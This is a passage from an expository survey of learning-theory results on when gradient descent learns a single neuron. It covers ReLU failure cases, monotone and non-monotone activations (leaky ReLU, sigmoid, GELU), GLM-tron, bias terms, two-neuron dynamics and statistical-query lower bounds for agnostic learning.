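*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that two training examples can be enough to make gradient descent fail on a ReLU neuron. For instance, let x₁ = (1, −0.5) and x₂ = (0, 1), both with label 1. The weights (1.5, 1) fit both examples. But if ⟨w, x₁⟩ starts slightly below zero and ⟨w, x₂⟩ slightly above, only x₂ affects the gradient. Gradient descent then moves w along x₂ until it fits that example, which lowers ⟨w, x₁⟩ to about −0.5, so the neuron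 outputs zero on x₁ for the rest of training.

### Activations with no flat parts

Both failures depend on the flat half of the ReLU. Theorem 3.2 shows that gradient descent succeeds from any starting point if the activation's slope is at least some γ > 0 everywhere. The proof looks at whether a gradient step brings w closer to v, which for small steps depends on the sign of

⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ = E[(σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨v, x⟩)) · σ′(⟨w, x⟩) · (⟨w, x⟩ − ⟨v, x⟩)].

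If σ is non-decreasing, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, so the product is never negative. If the slope is also at least γ, the first factor is at least γ times as large as the last, and the whole expression is at least

γ²E[⟨w − v, x⟩²] ≥ γ²λ‖w − v‖².

λ is the smallest mean square of the inputs along any direction. Every sufficiently small step reduces the distance to v by at least a fixed percentage if λ is positive, the slope is bounded above, and the inputs have a finite mean square length.

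The leaky ReLU, max{z, 0.1z}, satisfies this condition with γ = 0.1. On the d inputs of Theorem 3.1, λ is 1/d, so gradient descent learns a leaky ReLU on the same inputs where it fails to learn an ordinary one. But the guaranteed convergence is very slow. For Gaussian inputs with d = 100, the theorem requires a step size below 10⁻⁶ and then guarantees only that the squared distance shrinks by one part in 10⁸ per step.

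### Monotone activations on spread-out inputs

The ReLU and the sigmoid don't satisfy Theorem 3.2, because the ReLU is flat below zero and the sigmoid's slope approaches zero at both ends. Assumption 4.1 weakens the condition on the activation and strengthens the one on the inputs:

- The activation is non-decreasing, and its slope is at least γ between 0 and 2α.
- When we project the inputs onto the plane spanned by w and v, their density is at least β everywhere within a distance α of the origin. This must hold for every w.

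Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy the second condition with constants that don't depend on d, because their projection onto any plane is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. For α = 2, β is about 0.02.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 starts from the same expectation. Its integrand is never negative, so leaving out some of the inputs can only lower it. Keep only the inputs for which ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨v, x⟩ are both positive and the projection onto the plane has length at most α. If w has length at most 2, both weighted sums are between 0 and 2α, where the slope is at least γ, so the integrand is at least γ²⟨w − v, x⟩². In the plane, these inputs fill a slice of a disc. If the angle between w and v is at most π − δ, the slice has an angle of at least δ, and integrating over it gives

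⟨∇F(w), w − v⟩ ≥ (α⁴βγ²/(8√2)) sin³(δ/4)‖w − v‖².

Gradient steps therefore bring w closer to v unless the two point in almost opposite directions. In that case the slice is almost empty. For a ReLU, this means hardly any input activates both the learner's neuron and the target.

It remains to show that training never reaches this bad region. If w starts at a distance of less than 1 from v, the angle between them is below 90°, and since the distance keeps shrinking, the angle stays below 90°. Now

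‖w − v‖² = 1 − 2⟨w, v⟩ + ‖w‖²,

so a short starting vector is within a distance of 1 roughly when ⟨w, v⟩ is positive, which happens half the time. If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation τ ≤ 1/(d√2), the probability is at least ½ − τd/4 − 1.2^(−d). For d = 100 and τ = 0.001, this is 47.5%.

For a ReLU on spherically symmetric inputs, Yehudai and Shamir raise the probability to 1 − exp(−Ω(d)). They show that the angle between w and v never increases under gradient flow and that w can't collapse to the origin, so gradient flow can fail only from starting points almost opposite to v. This argument doesn't extend to all spread-out inputs. In an experiment with two-dimensional Gaussian inputs centred at (0, 1) and the target (1, 0), the angle increased at first, although gradient descent eventually found the target from all three starting points.

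Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, solved this problem by tracking the loss instead of the angle. For a ReLU,

F(w) = F(0) + ½E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)²] − E[σ(⟨w, x⟩)σ(⟨v, x⟩)].

If we shrink w, the second term shrinks quadratically and the third only linearly. A short enough w therefore has a lower loss than F(0), as long as some inputs activate both neurons. At every critical point other than the target, the loss equals F(0). With small enough steps the loss never rises, so gradient descent that starts below F(0) can't end up at any of these points. Under mild additional conditions on the inputs, starting from such a w raises the success probability from about one half to 1 − exp(−Ω(d)), even without spherical symmetry.

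### Leaving the slope out of the update

Theorem 3.1 describes a limit of standard gradient descent, because other algorithms can learn the same neuron easily. The gradient for an example contains the factor σ′(⟨w, x⟩), which is zero wherever the ReLU is flat. GLM-tron, an algorithm from *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (2011), leaves this factor out:

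w ← w + E[(y − σ(⟨w, x⟩))x].

On the inputs of Theorem 3.1, a weight with the wrong sign now moves in the right direction until the neuron becomes active.

A short calculation shows that the method works on any distribution inside the unit ball if σ is non-decreasing with slope at most 1. Let Δ = σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨v, x⟩). Then Δ never has the opposite sign to ⟨w − v, x⟩ and is never larger in size, so one update changes ‖w − v‖² by

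−2E[Δ⟨w − v, x⟩] + ‖E[Δx]‖² ≤ −2E[Δ²] + E[Δ²] = −E[Δ²].

If w starts at zero, the squared distance starts at 1 and can't become negative, so the mean squared error E[Δ²] must fall to ε or below within 1/ε updates, whatever the dimension. This calculation uses exact averages, but a modest number of examples is enough in practice.

A neuron can be learned even when its activation is unknown. Adam Kalai and Ravi Sastry's 2009 algorithm, Isotron, alternates these updates with isotonic regression, which finds the best non-decreasing function from the current weighted sums to the labels. The 2011 paper's version, L-Isotron, learns any neuron whose activation is monotone and Lipschitz.

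*Finite-Sample Analysis of Learning High-Dimensional Single ReLU Neuron* (2023) studies GLM-tron on inputs similar to those of Theorem 3.1, in which eᵢ and −eᵢ are equally likely. Its error bound has the same form as the bound for SGD on a linear function. With exact labels, small gradient steps on these inputs would move a weight of the wrong sign towards zero but never past it.

### Neurons with a bias

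A bias is a weight on an additional input that always equals 1. Because this input never varies, Assumption 4.1 fails however well spread the other inputs are. Vardi and colleagues show that adding a bias substantially changes the problem of learning a ReLU neuron.

Suppose that every input has length at most c. If a neuron with weight vector w has a bias below −c‖w‖, it outputs zero on every input and the gradient vanishes. The parameters that satisfy this condition form a cone of critical points. Without a bias, the only critical point other than the target is the origin, under mild assumptions.

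If the bias is initialized randomly like the other weights, training may begin inside this cone. When inputs are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r and initial weights uniformly from between −1 and 1, the neuron is stuck from the beginning with probability above ½ − r√d. For d = 100 and r = 0.01, this lower bound is 40%.

Software libraries often start the bias at zero, which avoids this problem but not a related one. If the target neuron's bias is so negative that the neuron is active only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball, about half of all starting points share no active inputs with it, and gradient flow doesn't converge to the target. This hardly matters on uniform inputs, where the target is zero almost everywhere and predicting zero is nearly perfect, but it does matter when half of the inputs lie in the cap. When the target's bias is positive or only slightly negative, training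 from a short starting vector with zero bias converges to the target with probability 1 − exp(−Ω(d)), by the same argument about the loss.

This positive result also shows that gradient descent can learn a neuron that random features cannot approximate efficiently. A random-feature model has random hidden weights that stay fixed, as in Vempala and Wilmes's work, and many analyses of very wide networks reduce training to roughly this case. Vardi and colleagues cite proofs that random features need a number of neurons exponential in d to approximate a single ReLU with a bias on Gaussian inputs, so these analyses can't explain how gradient descent learns one.

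If the error is fixed and the ReLU's weights and bias don't grow with d, the exponential bound can't apply, because a polynomial of fixed degree approximates the neuron and polynomially many features suffice. But for a small error, the degree is so high that using one feature per monomial would take far too many features in practice.

### Activations that rise and fall

Many language models, including BERT and GPT-2, use the GELU activation, zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below z. The GELU isn't monotone, because it falls from zero to about −0.17 as z increases to −0.75, and then rises. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (Wu, 2022) shows that gradient descent can still learn a neuron with this activation on Gaussian inputs.

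Wu's clearest result keeps w at unit length, as Ben Arous and colleagues do. With m = ⟨w, v⟩ and Hermite coefficients c_k, gradient flow then follows

dm/dt = (1 − m²)(c₁² + 2c₂²m + 3c₃²m² + …).

If the second bracket is positive, m increases. Only the terms with even k can be negative, so m reaches 1 from any starting point other than −v if c₁² is larger than the sum of kc_k² over even k. The GELU is z/2 plus an even function, so c₁² = 0.25, which is larger than its sum of 0.206. For the ReLU, the two quantities are both 0.25, but m still reaches 1 because the even terms cancel c₁² only at m = −1.

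Wu also proves a theorem for general spread-out inputs. With the constants printed in the paper, the GELU does not satisfy the theorem's condition in the Gaussian case, although Wu says it does. The condition requires a certain quantity to exceed 0.14, and for the GELU that quantity is at most 0.003. The guarantee for the GELU therefore comes from the Gaussian analysis.

Another way to handle the GELU is to turn it into a monotone activation. The GELU is negative exactly when its input z is negative, so replacing negative labels with zero changes the target to max{0, GELU(z)}, which never decreases. *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* (2023) uses this step to extend an algorithm for monotone activations to the GELU and the similar Swish.

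Without a linear part, the starting point can matter much more. Wu's example is the sum of the second and third Hermite polynomials, for which

dm/dt = (1 − m²)m(2 + 3m).

If m starts slightly above zero, it increases to 1. If it starts slightly below, it decreases to −⅔ and stays at that bad local minimum. A random start fails about half the time.

The square z² and the absolute value |z| have no linear part either, but they are even, so −v is as good a solution as v. Gradient descent moves w toward whichever of the two is closer. Learning a neuron with either activation is a form of phase retrieval. Chen and Shen (2025), in *Learning single index model with gradient descent*, report that with enough noise-free examples, gradient descent from a random start typically gets close to v or −v in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples.

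A better starting point removes this delay. The average of yxxᵀ reveals v up to its sign, as it does for a slow cosine. Chen and Shen start from the leading eigenvector of a similar matrix, in which the labels are transformed to limit the influence of large values. When this starting point lies in the well-behaved region around one of the two solutions, gradient descent converges exponentially fast.

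Monotonicity is therefore sufficient on spread-out inputs but not necessary. A positive slope near zero isn't necessary either. The ramp min{1, max{0, z − 1}} is flat for z < 1, so gradient descent that starts at w = 0 never moves. But on Gaussian inputs, gradient descent from a random start of unit length leads to the target, because c₁ is positive and m always increases for a non-decreasing activation.

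| Activation | Slope bounded below everywhere (Theorem 3.2) | Non-decreasing, with slope bounded below near zero (Assumption 4.1) | Gradient descent on Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | Yes | Yes | Succeeds from any start |
| ReLU | No | Yes | Succeeds with high probability |
| Sigmoid | No | Yes | Succeeds with high probability at unit length |
| GELU | No | No | Succeeds with high probability at unit length |
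| z² | No | No | Finds v or −v |
| \|z\| | No | No | Finds v or −v |
| cos(γz) | No | No | Finds v or −v if γ is fixed; fails if γ grows like a power of d |

The last four activations fail both tests, but only the cosine can become hard to learn. A high-frequency cosine is hard because its low-degree Hermite coefficients are almost zero, which a test for monotonicity doesn't measure. Monotonicity also doesn't guarantee that a neuron can be learned, since gradient descent fails to learn the ReLU, which is monotone, for some input distributions.

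### From one ReLU to two

Training even two ReLUs together leads to more complicated behaviour. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a learner of the same form as the target max{0, ⟨v₁, x⟩} + max{0, ⟨v₂, x⟩}, where the inputs are Gaussian and v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at most 90° apart. They prove that every critical point at which both of the learner's weight vectors are non-zero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction of descent.

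Gradient flow from very small weights first turns both neurons towards the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂, where they act as a single neuron and the loss levels off. When v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, this plateau is at about 13% of the loss at zero weights. For typical starting points, the neurons later separate, and each converges to one of the target vectors.

Both neurons move toward the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂ because that direction gives a linear signal, while the difference between v₁ and v₂ appears only at degree 2. With a specially structured initialization, the neurons escape the plateau in time logarithmic in d, so this plateau is a much milder obstacle than that of a high-frequency cosine.

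### Labels that no neuron fits

When the labels are arbitrary rather than generated by a neuron, the squared loss of a single sigmoid neuron can have many local minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons* (1996) that n examples in d dimensions can produce ⌊n/d⌋^d of them. For instance, 100 examples in ten dimensions can produce 10¹⁰.

The construction starts in one dimension, with inputs of very different sizes. Each example creates a dip in the error at a different scale of the weight w, where the errors of the other examples are almost constant, so the dips don't cancel. In d dimensions, each example lies along one coordinate axis, so the total error is a sum of functions that each depend on a single weight. Any combination of one dip per axis is then a local minimum.

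The proof assumes that the error is a continuous, bounded function of the weighted sum, as it is for a sigmoid with the squared loss, and that no neuron fits the labels exactly. If some neuron does fit them and the activation is monotone, the error never decreases along a straight line away from the solution. It can stay constant along part of that line, though, which is how gradient descent gets stuck when training a ReLU.

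Changing the loss can remove the local minima. For any increasing, differentiable activation, Auer and colleagues define a matching loss that is convex in w, even when no neuron fits the labels. For the sigmoid, this is the logistic loss. The gradient of the matching loss is the GLM-tron update with the sign reversed, so GLM-tron is gradient descent on a convex function. But the w that minimizes the matching loss may not minimize the squared loss, so this doesn't solve the original problem for arbitrary labels.

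Lower bounds suggest that no efficient algorithm can learn a neuron agnostically, which means predicting nearly as well as the best single neuron when the labels are arbitrary. The 2011 paper on GLM-tron observes that this problem is at least as hard as learning parities with noise. *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* (Goel, Gollakota and Klivans, 2020) proves a statistical-query (SQ) lower bound for Gaussian inputs in d dimensions. The learner's predictions must correlate with the labels to within ε of the best single neuron's correlation. For a ReLU, an SQ algorithm needs either a tolerance below d^(−(1/ε)^b) or more than 2^(d^c)·ε queries, where b and c are positive constants.

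Their proof shows how to use an agnostic learner for one neuron to learn a whole two-layer network with random ±1 labels, which is known to be hard for SQ algorithms. The procedure builds a predictor in rounds:

1. Compute how the current predictor should change on each input to reduce a suitable convex loss.
2. Treat these changes as labels and run the agnostic learner on them.
3. Mix its output into the predictor, with a weight of about 2/t in round t.

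The procedure needs an agnostic learner because no single neuron fits the labels in step 2. But the hidden network is built from an average of neurons, so while the predictor is worse than the network, at least one of those neurons correlates with the required changes. After T rounds, the excess loss is of order 1/T.

The same method gives superpolynomial SQ bounds for every non-polynomial activation. The bounds don't apply to polynomials of fixed degree, because linear regression on all monomials up to that degree does at least as well as the best neuron. For threshold neurons, the bound implies a sample size of about d^Θ(1/ε), and known algorithms need d^O(1/ε²). Both are polynomial in d if ε is a fixed constant, but at d = 100 and ε = 0.1 the lower bound is about 10²⁰, ignoring constants in the exponent.

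Approximate guarantees avoid this barrier. Let OPT be the smallest mean squared error of any neuron in the class. *Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (Wang, Zarifis and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error at most C·OPT + ε on Gaussian inputs. The constant C doesn't depend on the dimension d or on the activation, which can be any unknown monotone Lipschitz function, but the hardness results rule out C = 1. The number of examples the algorithm uses is proportional to d² times a polynomial in 1/ε, the Lipschitz constant and the largest allowed weight length W.

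A 2023 algorithm that Wang and colleagues cite works for more input distributions, but its error is of order W√OPT. When W is 1 and OPT is 0.0001, W√OPT is 0.01, which is a hundred times OPT.

Even if the learner knows the activation, the gradient of the squared loss can point in the wrong direction for some monotone Lipschitz activations. An algorithm from earlier in 2025 handles known activations by smoothing them with Gaussian noise and adjusting the amount of smoothing as w approaches the target.

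For unknown activations, Wang and colleagues use an eigenvector instead of a gradient. Let g(z) be the average of y times the component of x perpendicular to w, taken over inputs with ⟨w, x⟩ = z. With exact labels, g(z) is parallel to the component of v perpendicular to w. If the activation is also monotone, g(z) never points the opposite way, so the contributions from different values of z reinforce one another. The algorithm estimates this direction from the leading eigenvector of the average of g(z)g(z)ᵀ, without first estimating the activation. The analysis relies on special properties of Gaussian inputs. For more general distributions, finding a constant-factor algorithm is an open problem even for a single ReLU or threshold neuron with a bias.
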